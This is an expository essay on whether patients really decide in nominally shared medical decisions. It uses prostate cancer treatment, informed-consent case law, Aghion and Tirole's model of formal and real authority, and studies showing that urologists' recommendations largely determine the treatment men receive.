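# How expert recommendations dominate nominally shared decisions

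## Who is supposed to decide, and where the recommendation comes in

In modern medicine, the patient and the doctor nominally share treatment decisions. The patient has the legal right to accept or refuse what the doctor proposes. The doctor, who knows far more about the disease, sets out the options and often says which one the patient should take. That statement is a recommendation, also called advice here. Families of intensive care patients and clients of lawyers and financial advisers are in much the same position, but researchers have studied shared decisions most closely between doctors and patients.

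A 62-year-old man has a high blood test result, and a biopsy then shows cancer confined to the prostate, one grade above the lowest. If his other results are unremarkable, American doctors call this favorable intermediate risk. *Clinically Localized Prostate Cancer* (Eastham, Auffenberg and colleagues, 2022; amended 2026), the guideline of the American urologists and radiation oncologists, tells clinicians to discuss three options with him: surgery to remove the prostate, radiation, and active surveillance, which means regular testing and no treatment unless the cancer progresses. British doctors should offer the equivalent group the same three options, according to the charity Prostate Cancer UK.

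The best comparison of monitoring, surgery and radiotherapy comes from ProtecT, a British trial that randomly assigned 1,643 men to one of the three. Hamdy, Donovan and colleagues (2023) reported deaths and spread of the cancer after a median of 15 years. *Patient-Reported Outcomes 12 Years after Localized Prostate Cancer Treatment*, by Donovan, Hamdy and colleagues, reports side effects from questionnaires the men filled in every year.

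| Outcome in ProtecT | Monitoring | Surgery | Radiotherapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died of prostate cancer (15 years) | 3.1% | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| Cancer spread (15 years) | 9.4% | 4.7% | 5.0% |
| Wore pads for urinary leakage (years 7 to 12) | 9–11% | 18–24% | 3–8% |
| Had erections firm enough for intercourse (year 7) | 30% | 18% | 27% |
| Had fecal leakage (year 12) | 6% | 6% | 12% |

The differences in deaths are small enough that they could be due to chance. Among men with this patient's grade of cancer, the death rates were 4.3%, 4.9% and 5.0%, but each group had only four or five deaths, too few to rely on. The monitoring column counts everyone in the monitoring group, 61% of whom had had surgery or radiotherapy by 15 years, so it partly reflects the side effects of treatment. Hamdy and colleagues note that many of the early switches were made without evidence that the cancer had progressed,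 and attribute them to anxiety in the patients or their physicians. Rodríguez-Parras, Román-Ramos and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Radical Treatment to Structured Active Surveillance* that monitoring in ProtecT relied mainly on blood tests, whereas modern surveillance adds MRI scans and planned repeat biopsies.

The comparison of side effects also depends on when they are measured. NICE, the body that writes clinical guidance for England, gives doctors figures per 100 patients to use in this conversation. Six months after the choice, 66 of 100 men who had surgery had moderate or severe trouble with erections, against 29 of 100 under surveillance. At six years, the figures were 50 and 40.

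A man who would lie awake over an untreated cancer might sensibly accept a higher chance of wearing pads, while another might think five or ten more years of normal sex worth a somewhat higher chance that the cancer spreads. Eastham and colleagues call the choice "preference-sensitive", the usual term for choices between medically reasonable options whose merits depend on what the person values. Clinicians can still make a recommendation when a choice is preference-sensitive. In the same guideline, Eastham and colleagues advise them to recommend surveillance as the preferred option for low-risk prostate cancer, a grade below this patient's.

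### What informed consent requires

Patients have long had the right to refuse treatment, and courts have treated an operation without consent as a battery, an unlawful touching. The right to be told what they are consenting to, and what the alternatives are, came later. The classic American ruling on that right is the D.C. Circuit's *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972).

In 1958 Jerry Canterbury, a nineteen-year-old typist at the FBI, developed severe pain between his shoulder blades. A neurosurgeon, William Spence, told him he would have to undergo a laminectomy, the removal of the rear arch of a vertebra. Canterbury didn't object or ask what the operation involved. When his mother asked by telephone whether it was serious, Spence said it was no more serious than any other operation. The day after the surgery Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and within hours the lower half of his body was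 paralyzed. Spence later testified that paralysis can be expected in about one percent of laminectomies. He thought it was bad practice to tell patients this, because it might deter them from surgery they needed or upset them enough to spoil the result.

The judges disagreed, holding that consent is the informed exercise of a choice, which requires some knowledge of the options and their risks. Even when the right answer seems clear to the doctor, they held, choosing the direction is "the prerogative of the patient, not the physician". Most American courts that had faced the question asked only whether doctors in the area customarily disclosed such a risk. The D.C. Circuit refused to let the profession set its own duty and sent the case back for a new trial. Spence eventually won, according to Canterbury's obituary in the Valley News, but the ruling became a foundation of informed consent.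 In the opinion, the judges also called the patient's dependence on the doctor for information "well-nigh abject".

Britain's counterpart is the UK Supreme Court's decision in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery had diabetes, which makes a large baby more likely, and she faced a 9 to 10% risk that the baby's shoulders would stick during a vaginal birth. Her doctor did not tell her because most women who heard of the risk opted for a caesarean, which the doctor thought was not in their interests, according to the Legal Action Group's case digest, *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*. The baby's shoulders did stick, and he was born with serious disabilities. The court held that an adult of sound mind is entitled to decide which of the available treatments to undergo, if any. Doctors must therefore take reasonable care that patients know of the material risks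 "involved in any recommended treatment" and of any reasonable alternatives. Under the test quoted in the case note *Change in Doctors’ Information Obligations*, a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or ought to know that this particular patient would.

Both doctors kept quiet out of much the same concern, that an informed patient might choose something else. The two rulings barred doctors from steering patients this way but left them free to say what they think best. The British test more or less presupposes a recommendation, since the risks it covers are those of a recommended treatment.

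The doctor also keeps much of the control over which alternatives count as reasonable. In the UK Supreme Court's *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), a cardiologist had not discussed anti-inflammatory drugs with a patient who had chest pains, because in her professional judgment the drugs were not appropriate. The court held that a doctor need not mention an alternative she considers unreasonable, provided a responsible body of medical opinion supports her. Informed consent thus lets the patient refuse treatment or choose among options that the doctor has largely selected.

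### Three ways to divide the work

Those rules leave plenty of room to disagree about what a good consultation looks like, and writers on the subject usually contrast three models.

In the oldest model, the doctor decides and the patient goes along. Ethicists call this paternalism, and Spence practiced it. It has some merit when the patient is frightened and one treatment is plainly better. It works badly for the man choosing among surgery, radiation and surveillance, because the doctor cannot tell from a scan how much he would mind wearing incontinence pads.

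At the other extreme, the doctor reports the facts as neutrally as possible and the patient decides alone. This keeps the doctor's values out of the decision, but the patient has only a table of percentages to go on, even though the doctor may have watched hundreds of others live with the results.

In shared decision-making, clinician and patient discuss the options and the patient's values, then choose together. Ubbink, Shamoun and colleagues (2025), in *To what extent do general practitioners involve patients in decision-making?*, trace the idea to articles from 1980 and 1997 and call it the cornerstone of patient-centered care today. The reasoning is that professionals know the medical evidence, and patients know what matters most to them. If that is right, neither can make a preference-sensitive decision well without the other.

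### The steps, and the place of the recommendation

There is no agreed recipe. Bomhof-Roordink, Gärtner and colleagues (2019), in *Key components of shared decision making models*, collected 40 published models and counted what each contained. The usual sequence runs roughly like this:

- The clinician says that there is a choice to make and that more than one answer is sensible (22 of the 40 models). Models from 2010 onward include this step much more often than earlier ones, though studies of real consultations seldom find it.
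- The clinician describes the options with their benefits and harms (35 models).
- The two bring out the patient's values, goals and worries (26 models).
- They weigh the options against those values (23 models), and then make the decision or openly put it off (30 models).

The American prostate guideline uses a similar list from a federal health agency, called SHARE: seek the patient's participation, help the patient compare the options, assess the patient's values, reach a decision together, and evaluate it afterwards.

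SHARE has no separate step for a recommendation, and only 10 of the 40 models include one. That proportion has fallen since 2015. Bomhof-Roordink and colleagues take the decline to mean that the models' developers want professionals' preferences to influence patients as little as possible, but they are not sure patients want this. Patients may consider a recommendation part of sharing the decision. The researchers think a recommendation that incorporates the patient's informed preferences is fully compatible with shared decision-making.

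On that view the order of events matters a lot. A urologist who opens with "I'd have it out" is recommending before he knows what the man cares about. If he asks first about leakage, sex and living with an untreated cancer, he can recommend whichever option suits the answers, and the man has a preference of his own to hold the advice up against. (Whether a late recommendation really protects that preference is something only experiments can settle.)

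The models are vaguer about the end of the process. In fourteen of them, the patient and the professional are supposed to reach agreement, and in nine of those they must agree on the final decision itself. In ten models, only the professional has anything to do.

All of this assumes that the patient can take part. When a patient is too ill to do so, a surrogate, usually a relative, decides instead. The surrogate has to work out what the patient would have wanted, often within days and with little information beyond the doctor's prognosis.

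The default option is what happens if a person makes no active choice. In American hospitals, for instance, staff normally try to restart a stopped heart unless a doctor has written an order against it. If the man with prostate cancer never decides, nobody operates on him. If his clinic booked every new patient a surgery date to keep or cancel, he would have the same three options, but the default would be surgery.

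### Who decided?

Suppose the urologist recommends surgery, and the man agrees and signs the consent form. Legally, he has made the decision. Now suppose that nearly all of this urologist's patients agree to surgery, while nearly all the patients of a colleague across town who favors surveillance agree to surveillance.

Rodríguez-Parras and colleagues cite records of 20,809 American men with low-risk prostate cancer, from 349 practices. The share under surveillance rose from 26.5% in 2014 to 59.6% in 2021, and ranged from 4% to 78% across individual practices. Some of that spread must come from differences among the patients, and the figures rest on automated extraction from electronic records, so they cannot isolate what the doctors advised. Still, it seems unlikely that men's feelings about leakage and cancer vary that much between practices, so doctors' recommendations may explain part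 of the difference.

If the recommendation nearly always prevails, the patient may have formal authority (the recognized right to make or veto the decision) without real authority (effective control over the outcome). A high rate of agreement is not enough to tell. The doctor may have listened first and recommended what the patient already wanted, or the patient may have gladly handed the decision over or kept a doubt to himself. Bomhof-Roordink and colleagues suggest that it may matter little who makes the final call, as long as the process is shared. If they are right, the process matters a great deal, particularly whether a different preference in the patient would have led to a different treatment.

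## How to tell whether the person who approves is deciding

Economists have studied the same problem inside companies. Shareholders can overrule the board, the board can overrule the executives, and the executives can overrule the heads of divisions, yet proposals often pass through these levels unchanged. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) presents a mathematical model of how one person can have the right to decide while another controls the decision. The model is about bosses and subordinates, but it also fits patients and doctors fairly well.

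### A model of rubber-stamping

The patient holds the right to decide, and the doctor advises her. Several treatments are possible, and they all look alike until somebody investigates. At least one is so bad that a person who knows nothing would rather do nothing than pick at random. The patient and the doctor each try to learn about the treatments. The patient succeeds with probability E and the doctor with probability e. Whoever succeeds learns exactly how good every treatment is, and whoever fails learns nothing.

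If the patient is informed, she takes her favorite, whatever the doctor proposes. If only the doctor is informed, he proposes his own favorite and she approves it. If neither is, nothing happens. Her expected payoff is therefore:

E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)

- B is the value to her of her best option.
- α (alpha), which lies between 0 and 1, measures how close their interests are. The doctor's favorite is worth α·B to her on average. In the simplest version of the model, α is just the chance that they have the same favorite.
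- g(E) is the cost of the effort she puts into learning, which climbs steeply as she approaches certainty.

The first term covers the cases she settles herself, and the second covers those the doctor settles.

Suppose the patient knows enough to choose in 10% of cases (E = 0.1) and the doctor, independently, in 90% (e = 0.9). The patient decides the first 10%. The doctor decides 90% of the remaining cases, or 81% of the total. In the other 9%, neither knows enough and they choose nothing. So the doctor decides 81 of every 91 cases in which they choose something, or 89%, although the patient could have vetoed any of them.

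It is reasonable for her to approve proposals she cannot check. If α is 0.8, her payoff before the cost of effort is about 0.75B, compared with 0.1B if she rejected all such proposals. Aghion and Tirole write that an uninformed holder of authority "optimally rubber-stamps" the proposal.

This result depends on an assumption, stated in a footnote, that even a proposal that suits the adviser better than the holder leaves her no worse off than doing nothing. Surgery doesn't fit this assumption, because the wrong operation can leave a patient worse off than no operation. If it would harm her as much as the right one would help her, approving blindly benefits her on average only when the doctor is right more than half the time. But the veto is also more useful when some proposals are harmful. If the patient can verify what the doctor shows her, she can refuse to approve anything until he shows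 her that his proposal isn't harmful.

In the model, the patient keeps studying her options until the marginal disutility of effort equals (1 − αe)·B, her gain from being informed instead of relying on the doctor. That gain shrinks as the doctor becomes better informed and as their interests converge. A patient with an excellent, trustworthy doctor thus has the least reason to study her options, and to an observer she'll look the most like a rubber stamp. Urgency also discourages checking. Aghion and Tirole mention the outside examiners of a doctoral thesis, who usually have to accept it if they get involved only after it is finished.

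The adviser also chooses how much to tell. In the model, when interests diverge enough, a subordinate does better to withhold information from a boss who can overrule him, because a well-informed boss may pick something else. Spence and the doctor who treated Nadine Montgomery each withheld a risk for roughly this reason. They seem to have been thinking of the patient's good, whereas the model's adviser is after a private benefit, but the same algebra applies because α below 1 requires only that adviser and boss would sometimes choose differently.

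### Why a high agreement rate proves little

The agreement rate, which is the share of cases in which the choice made is the one the expert recommended, can't alone show whether the patient is deciding. In the simplest version of the model, an uninformed patient always agrees and an informed one agrees with probability α, so the rate is (1 − E) + E·α, where E is the probability that the patient is informed. If E is 0.1 and α is 0.8, the rate is 98%. If α drops to 0.5, so that the doctor and an informed patient prefer the same option only half the time, the rate is still 95%. A fully informed patient who decides every case herself also has a 95% agreement rate if she and her doctor prefer the same option 95% of the time.

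Counting refusals can also understate the approver's influence, because an adviser who expects a refusal may not make the proposal. Aghion and Tirole call this self-censorship. For example, a urologist who has learned that a patient dreads surgery may never recommend it, so the patient has partly shaped the recommendation he then accepts.

Imagine two clinics, Hill and River, where the doctors recommend surgery to every patient with a certain condition. At both, 90% of these patients have the surgery. Now suppose the doctors switch to recommending surveillance to everyone.

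| | Hill | River |
|---|---|---|
| Choose surgery when the doctor recommends surgery | 90% | 90% |
| Choose surgery when the doctor recommends surveillance | 90% | 10% |
| Effect of the recommendation | 0 points | 80 points |

Hill's patients wanted surgery anyway, and the doctors happened to agree with them. At River, the doctors determine what most patients get. Nobody could have used the original records to tell the clinics apart.

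The political scientist Robert Dahl made this point much earlier. In *The Concept of Power*, he imagined standing on a street corner and silently commanding all the drivers to keep to the right. They all do, but he has no power over them because they would have done so anyway. His measure of power, which *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* restates, is the difference between two probabilities, as in the bottom row of the table. Brian Barry applied similar reasoning to people getting what they want. *Power and luck* (2012) explains that Barry used "luck" for the chance of getting what you want without trying, and "decisiveness" for how much trying adds to that chance. A patient whose doctor always happens to recommend what she would have picked is lucky in Barry's sense. Whether she is also decisive depends on what would happen if the doctor recommended something else.

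### Three better tests

Varying the expert's recommendation shows how much it affects the choice. The effect is the share of people who choose an option when the expert recommends it, minus the share who choose it when the expert recommends the alternative. If nobody does the opposite of what the doctor advises, River's 80-point effect means that 80 of every 100 patients would have chosen whichever option the doctor recommended, 10 would have had surgery regardless and 10 would have refused it regardless.

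To measure how much a recommendation affects patients' choices, researchers have to vary it, preferably at random. Comparing patients whose doctors gave different advice isn't enough, because doctors tend to recommend surgery to the people it suits. A large effect could also reflect a reasonable response by patients, since a recommendation carries information and a patient who knows little should probably move some way toward it.

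Researchers can record what patients want before the doctor gives any advice, and then look only at those who wanted something other than what the doctor recommended. The overall agreement rate doesn't show how often these patients get their way. Suppose that 80 of 100 patients already want what the doctor goes on to recommend, and all 80 take it. Of the other 20, ten switch to the doctor's recommendation and ten keep their original choice. In another group of 100, 90 already want what the doctor recommends and take it, and the other ten all keep their original choice. Both groups have an agreement rate of 90%, but the patient's preference prevailed in half the conflicts in the first group and in all of them in the second.

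The best time to record a patient's preference is after she has the facts and before she hears the recommendation, since it may be right to override a preference she stated before learning about side effects. Self-censorship is also a problem for this test, because a doctor who knows what the patient wants may avoid recommending against it.

In an experiment, a researcher can test whether people are deciding for themselves by recommending an option that is worse on everything they care about and seeing who rejects it. The useful measure is how much more often a person rejects bad recommendations than good ones. Someone who rejects 30% of both is rejecting advice without regard to its quality. For a preference-sensitive decision, the recommendation has to be bad by that person's own values, or the test measures only whether she shares the researcher's taste.

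An uninformed patient in Aghion and Tirole's model would do badly on all three tests. She follows whatever the doctor proposes, gives up any hunch she started with and can't tell good advice from bad, but she is doing the best she can with what she knows. The tests measure whether her judgment affects the outcome, not whether it should. Many patients would say that they have decided to do what the doctor recommends.

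### What role patients want

In 2002, interviewers for the General Social Survey read American adults the statement "I prefer to leave decisions about my medical care up to my doctor" (item *docdecid*). Of the 2,765 people in the sample, 52% agreed, yet 96% wanted doctors to offer them choices and ask for their opinions.

For *Participating in decision-making at the end of life* (2026), Engelberts, Rietjens and colleagues surveyed 1,076 people with cancer and a limited life expectancy in 11 countries. About 95% wanted to be involved in decisions about their care, and 44% preferred the doctors to make all of them, so most of that 44% must also have wanted to be involved. These answers are consistent if being involved means hearing the options and having a say, and deciding means making the final choice.

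Ruhnke, Tak and Meltzer (2020), in *Association of Preferences for Participation in Decision-making With Care Satisfaction*, used the same statement as the General Social Survey in 13,902 admissions to a Chicago hospital, and 71% agreed with it. Patients who definitely disagreed were about twice as likely as those who definitely agreed to lack confidence and trust in their doctors (7.9% against 3.9%). Patients gave their preferences early in the stay, so the care that followed probably did not shape those preferences, although bad experiences in the past might explain both the wish for control and the distrust. This roughly fits the model, in which people who think the doctor's interests match their own have less reason to keep control.

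Most other studies use the Control Preferences Scale, five statements ranging from "I make the decision" to "I leave all decisions to my doctor". Researchers also give it to relatives deciding for intensive care patients, as in *Role Mismatch in Medical Decision-Making Participation Is Associated with Anxiety and Depression*, which includes the wording. The scale's "passive" label needs some care because it covers both patients who want the doctor to make the final decision after seriously considering their opinion and patients who want no part in it.

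*Patients preferred and perceived level of involvement*, a review of 31 cancer studies, found that in the median study 25% of patients wanted an active role, 46% a shared one and 27% a passive one. Individual studies vary widely. In *Randomized trial of electronic health record implemented AI risk prediction*, 8% of kidney transplant patients wanted a passive role, compared with 49% of patients with digestive cancers in *Patients' preferences in therapeutic decision-making in digestive oncology*.

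Part of this spread comes from the questions. *Patient preferences for shared decisions* (Chewning, Bylund and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 115 studies and found that the measure influenced the roles patients said they preferred. According to *Congruence between patients' preferred and perceived participation in medical decision-making*, a review of 44 studies, patients more often want a passive role when asked about decisions in general than when asked about a specific treatment. They also give more passive answers when asked after the decision, perhaps because people come to prefer the role they had. In *Patients' Preferences for Participation in Treatment Decision-Making at the End of Life*, nearly all the people with advanced cancer who were interviewed found it hard to pick one statement describing their preferred role. They could imagine wanting different roles for different decisions.

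Patients seem to want more say than they used to. Among the studies Chewning and colleagues found, a majority of patients preferred to share decisions in 50% of those from before 2000 and 71% of the later ones. *A meta-analysis on the role older adults with cancer favour* (2023), which pooled 33 studies of 17,197 adults, found a further shift toward active roles over the most recent decade, with no difference between people above and below 65. Still, a sizeable minority want someone else to make the final choice, and refusing that wish would be an odd way to protect their autonomy.

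### When deferring makes sense

The case for deferring on facts is strong. Suppose a doctor picks the treatment with the better survival rate 90% of the time, and a patient who has spent an evening reading about it picks correctly 60% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, they will disagree in 42% of cases, and the doctor will be right in six out of seven of those disagreements. The patient's doubts are therefore only weak evidence that the doctor is wrong. They become much stronger evidence when she knows something the doctor doesn't, for instance that she stopped taking her pills a month ago.

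The usual reply, which is also the reasoning behind shared decision-making, is that a doctor who knows what a treatment will do still doesn't know how much this patient will mind. In the model's terms, medical expertise raises e but doesn't directly raise α. A perfectly informed doctor with a low α will reliably recommend the wrong thing.

Patients appear to make the same distinction. Kraetschmer, Irvine and Deber (1996), in *What Role Do Patients Wish to Play in Treatment Decision Making?*, surveyed 300 people having an angiogram, an X-ray of the blood vessels, at a Toronto hospital. They asked separately about "problem solving", meaning finding the one right answer, and "decision making", meaning choosing which set of outcomes one wants. On a scale from 1 (doctor only) to 5 (patient only), 98.4% of the problem-solving scores fell between 1 and 3, while 78% of the decision-making scores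 fell between 3 and 5. Both ranges include the midpoint, so many of these scores may reflect a wish to share, but few patients wanted to hand over the choice between outcomes.

How much people hand over also depends on the illness. In *Preferred problem solving and decision-making role in fertility treatment*, 246 women who had been through an unsuccessful round of IVF answered questions about two imaginary situations. Only 2% would leave both problem solving and decision making to the doctor for fertility treatment, while 41% would for chest pain. This may be because nearly everyone with chest pain wants to stay alive, so the doctor's and patient's aims hardly differ, whereas sensible women disagree about how many more rounds of IVF to go through. The women's experience of fertility treatment may also have made them more confident about it.

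Doctors can fairly object that facts and values aren't completely separate. The man with prostate cancer has never worn pads, and he may be wrong about how much they would bother him. A urologist who has followed hundreds of men after treatment knows how men in general adapt, and he can tell the patient this ("most of my patients say they get used to it") without choosing for him. So the argument for deference supports following the doctor on what will probably happen, and perhaps on how patients usually come to feel about it. It supports following the final recommendation only if the doctor has found out what this patient cares about, or if everyone wants the same thing.

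### Delegation and acquiescence

Some patients would rather not choose between outcomes either. *Doctors as Appointed Fiduciaries* defends a patient's right to appoint the doctor to decide for her, as an optional arrangement. This is delegation, because she knowingly lets the expert decide. A patient who acquiesces goes along with the expert while holding back a doubt or a different preference, sometimes because she fears the doctor's reaction. Both patients nod and sign the form, and varying the recommendation would have the same large effect on what each one approves.

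To delegate a decision, a person has to know that there is a choice and that it is hers, and she has to be able to take it back. In *Examining chronic care patient preferences for involvement in health‐care decision making*, Zizzo, Bell and colleagues (2016) interviewed 20 people with Parkinson's disease at a Montreal clinic. Some wanted the doctor to make the final decision, but said they would still have to consent to it. One of them had enough confidence in the doctor to give them the benefit of the doubt even on frightening treatments such as electrodes in the brain, but said that a treatment the patient didn't want would not go ahead.

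Something similar seems true of many patients in *Understanding older women's decision making and coping*, a study of breast cancer treatment. Women who followed the doctor's recommendation often chose to learn very little about the alternative, and emphasized their trust in the medical team. Choosing not to learn is close to the model's optimal choice when α is high. By contrast, a 73-year-old woman in *Decision-Making of Older Patients in Context of the Doctor-Patient Relationship*, a German interview study, can hardly have delegated the choice, because she didn't think it was hers. She said of her doctor that "if the decisions are important, then he makes them alone anyway".

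Aghion and Tirole also distinguish voluntarily giving up authority from rubber-stamping. Their example is a boss who could overrule a subordinate but builds a reputation for doing so only in important matters. Patients often do the reverse. Of the 65 people who filled in Zizzo and colleagues' questionnaire, 57% agreed that they would want the doctor to take greater control as an illness became worse. This is compatible with Aghion and Tirole's model, because although higher stakes are a reason to learn more, serious illness also makes learning harder, and patient and doctor may agree more about the goal. A patient's silence on a major decision therefore doesn't show that she thought it unimportant.

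We also can't assume that people give up control lightly. *The Lure of Authority* (Fehr, Herz and Wilkening, 2013) reports that players in a laboratory game often kept the right to decide even when they would have earned more by handing it over. Those players were not ill, though, and illness may well change how much people want to be in charge.

One survey item, that you should go along with your doctor's advice even if you disagree with it, comes close to measuring acquiescence directly. In Zizzo and colleagues' sample, 34% agreed and 46% disagreed. In *Patient engagement in decision making and associated factors among outpatients*, a survey of 406 people with chronic diseases at public hospitals in Ethiopia, 87% agreed with a very similar statement. But the item doesn't specify whether the patient tells the doctor about the disagreement. Someone who agrees with it might voice the disagreement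 and then accept the advice as a matter of policy, which is a strong form of delegation.

Studies that ask patients both which role they wanted and which they had provide better evidence that some passivity is unchosen. The two roles matched for 60% of patients on average in the review of 44 studies, and for 70% in the median study of the cancer review. So roughly a third of patients did not have the role they wanted, and in the larger review, these patients generally wanted more participation than they got.

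To tell whether a patient is deciding, a doctor can ask him, before she recommends anything, how much say he wants in the decision and which way he is leaning. If he has no leaning and wants her to decide, he is following her advice by choice. If he wanted the final say and was leaning toward surveillance, then agrees to surgery without comment, he may have changed his mind, but she has good reason to ask him why.

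## How often patients receive the treatment their doctor recommends

Most studies of how men choose a treatment for prostate cancer ask them to recall the decision afterwards, when the outcome may have affected their memory. For *Physician Recommendations Trump Patient Preferences in Prostate Cancer Treatment Decisions*, Scherr, Fagerlin and colleagues (2017) instead collected each piece of information as it arose.

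### Prostate cancer at four veterans' hospitals

They followed 257 American men recruited between 2008 and 2012 at Veterans Affairs hospitals in Ann Arbor, Durham, Pittsburgh and San Francisco. Pathologists had given the men's cancers a Gleason score of 6 (the lowest grade) or 7 (the next one up). The cancer of the 62-year-old in the opening example would have scored 7. The American urologists' guideline at the time accepted both surveillance and active treatment (surgery or radiation) for either grade.

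Each man first received a decision aid explaining the disease and its treatments. A research assistant then read out the treatments and asked which ones he thought he might have if he turned out to have cancer. The researchers classed him as preferring active treatment if he was interested in surgery or radiation but not surveillance, as preferring surveillance if the reverse was true, and otherwise as neutral. They also measured his interest in sex and his anxiety about prostate cancer, since either might give him a reason to lean one way. They recorded his visit to the urologist, and coders scored how strongly the urologist recommended each option. The researchers found the treatment received in the charts of 216 men and excluded five who had had something other than surgery, radiation or surveillance, leaving 211.

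| The urologist's strongest recommendation | Men | Had surgery or radiation |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery or radiation | 118 | 97 (82%) |
| Neither side over the other | 56 | 14 (25%) |
| Surveillance | 37 | 2 (5%) |

Of the 155 men whose urologist recommended either active treatment or surveillance, 132 (85%) followed the advice. Active treatment was 77 percentage points more common among men advised to have it than among men advised to choose surveillance. That is close to the 80-point difference at River, the imaginary clinic where the doctors' advice determined the treatment in most cases. But these urologists gave different advice to men with different cancers, so differences between the cancers must account for some of the 77 points.

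The men's preferences before the visit had no visible effect on whether they had active treatment. Of the 211 men, 104 preferred active treatment and 32 preferred surveillance, and the two groups had active treatment at about the same rate.

To separate the influences, Scherr and colleagues used a regression, which estimates how well each factor predicts an outcome while holding the others constant. They added the factors in three stages and checked whether each stage improved their predictions of who had active treatment. They began with the hospital, the version of the decision aid, the man's age and his Gleason score. Adding his initial preference, interest in sex and anxiety improved the predictions no more than chance would (p = 0.45), but then adding the urologist's recommendation improved them a lot (p < 0.001).

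The recommendation was added to the analysis last, so its estimated effect includes only what the medical facts and the man's preferences had not explained. In this final stage, a recommendation for active treatment raised the odds of having it (the chance of having it divided by the chance of not having it) about sixfold compared with neutral advice, and a recommendation for surveillance cut them to about a quarter. The odds therefore differed about 27-fold between the two recommendations, compared with about 81-fold in the raw counts, which suggests that the medical facts account for a good part of the gap but not all of it.

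Men's preferences did not appear to affect their treatment indirectly either, by influencing what urologists recommended. Urologists recommended active treatment to 28 of 41 men who had preferred surveillance and to 72 of 121 who had preferred active treatment. They recommended surveillance to two men in the first group and 14 in the second. Their recommendations depended far more on the cancer's grade. They recommended active treatment to 110 of 127 men with Gleason 7 and to 34 of 125 with Gleason 6.

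These counts also partly show whose preference prevailed when patient and doctor disagreed. Urologists recommended surveillance to 14 men who had wanted active treatment. Only two men are known to have had active treatment after a recommendation for surveillance, so at most two of these 14 are known to have received the treatment they wanted. The counts don't show how many men received surveillance among the 28 who had wanted it but whose urologist recommended active treatment.

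The recordings help explain why the recommendations didn't follow the men's preferences. Urologists asked about erections or sexual activity in 67% of visits, but they asked how much sex mattered to the patient in only 12%, and connected it to the choice of treatment in 13%. One urologist told a patient that his erections would get worse with either treatment, and that only he could decide whether this would bother him. Only the patient can decide that, but a urologist who doesn't ask for his answer can't take it into account when recommending a treatment.

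Patients' preferences did occasionally decide the treatment. Among the 211 men, Scherr and colleagues found 11 whose treatment was unusual for their age and cancer, and most of the 11 received it because of their own preferences. One younger man with intermediate-risk cancer chose surveillance against his urologist's advice because he couldn't afford to miss work.

### Objections to the prostate study

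The weakest part of the study is its measure of preference. The men answered a hypothetical question before they knew whether they had cancer, and someone who hopes to avoid surgery may sensibly change his mind on learning that he has a Gleason 7 tumor. This objection is weaker for the other two measures, interest in sex and anxiety, neither of which predicted treatment. A diagnosis probably doesn't change how much a man values sex, at least not within weeks. The researchers measured anxiety again 7 to 10 days after the men learned their diagnosis, and the new scores correlated closely with the old ones (0.74) and gave much the same results.

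The study was also too small to rule out a moderate influence of preferences. In the second stage of the regression, the odds of getting active treatment were about 1.5 times as high for men who preferred it as for neutral men (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 3.6). The data are therefore compatible both with no influence and with a more than threefold increase in the odds.

A more basic problem is that the same medical facts can influence both the urologist's recommendation and the patient's choice. The regression controls for age and Gleason score, but urologists have other information too. For example, one recommended active treatment to an older man with low-risk cancer because an unusually large share of his biopsy samples contained cancer. If the patient drew the same conclusion from the biopsy himself, the regression would wrongly attribute his choice to the recommendation.

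One comparison avoids this problem. The men seem to have come from the trial described in *Head to head randomized trial of two decision aids for prostate cancer*, which randomly assigned men to a simple or a complex decision aid. Before the visit, the two groups differed in how many men were considering surveillance and radiation. Six months after diagnosis, their treatments were similar, with 46% of one group and 52% of the other under surveillance. Differences in illness can't easily explain why the groups had similar treatments despite their different preferences. But this estimate is also imprecise, since the true difference could be anything from 7 percentage points in one direction to 19 in the other.

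Surveillance was also less of an open option for some of the men than the urologists' guideline implied. In 2012 the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of American cancer centers, did not list surveillance for men with Gleason 7 cancer who could expect to live more than ten years, so urologists who steered those men toward treatment were following reputable advice. The men with Gleason 6 cancer are a better test of a preference-sensitive decision. Urologists recommended active treatment to 34 of them, surveillance to 34, and neither over the other to 57.

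Practice has changed a great deal since the veterans' study, so its figures for the share of men having each treatment are out of date. According to *Perceived barriers to the adoption of active surveillance in low-risk prostate cancer*, American oncologists formally endorsed surveillance as the preferred option for low-risk disease in 2016. *Patient and Context Factors in the Adoption of Active Surveillance* reports that 82% of 852 low-risk patients chose it. We would expect this change if patients mostly follow recommendations, but patients who weighed the new evidence for themselves might have made the same choice.

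Most of the 47 urologists were trainees, with an average age of 32, and a senior doctor joined some visits only at the end. More experienced urologists might ask more about what patients want, or might have more authority. Veterans' hospitals also treat patients who are older, sicker and poorer than average, which may make them more willing to follow advice.

### Other studies of prostate cancer

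Saigal and colleagues (2024), in *Identification of Preference "Phenotypes" in Men With Prostate Cancer*, addressed the timing problem by studying 250 men who already had a diagnosis. Before the visit, each man used software that measured how much he cared about survival, quality of life and recovery time. The software used conjoint analysis, a market-research technique that infers what people value from the trade-offs they make between features. The men fell into three groups. One worried most about recovery time and put the least value on a longer life, another had evenly spread concerns, and the third worried least about recovery time and surgical complications. A man's group did not predict his treatment, and the physician's recommendation was the only factor associated with choosing active treatment.

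This supports the earlier finding, but sorting 250 men into three broad groups discards much of what distinguishes them, which makes an influence of preferences harder to detect. In UCLA Health's *Study identifies unique treatment preference profiles in men with prostate cancer*, Saigal adds that physicians may have taken account of preferences the software didn't measure. The men were highly satisfied with their care, so whatever the recommendations did, they did not leave most patients feeling overruled. (Saigal is on the board of the company that produced the software.)

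Larger studies do find that patients' preferences have some influence. *Selecting Active Surveillance* (Hoffman, Lobo and colleagues, 2019) followed 1,171 men with low-risk cancer in a Californian health system. A urologist's recommendation for observation raised the odds of choosing it about eightfold. Men who were more concerned about quality of life after treatment were also more likely to choose observation, while men who put more weight on controlling the cancer were more likely to choose treatment. The odds ratios for these concerns, 1.2 and 1.5, probably refer to a single step on a rating scale, so they aren't directly comparable with the 8.2 for a urologist's recommendation.

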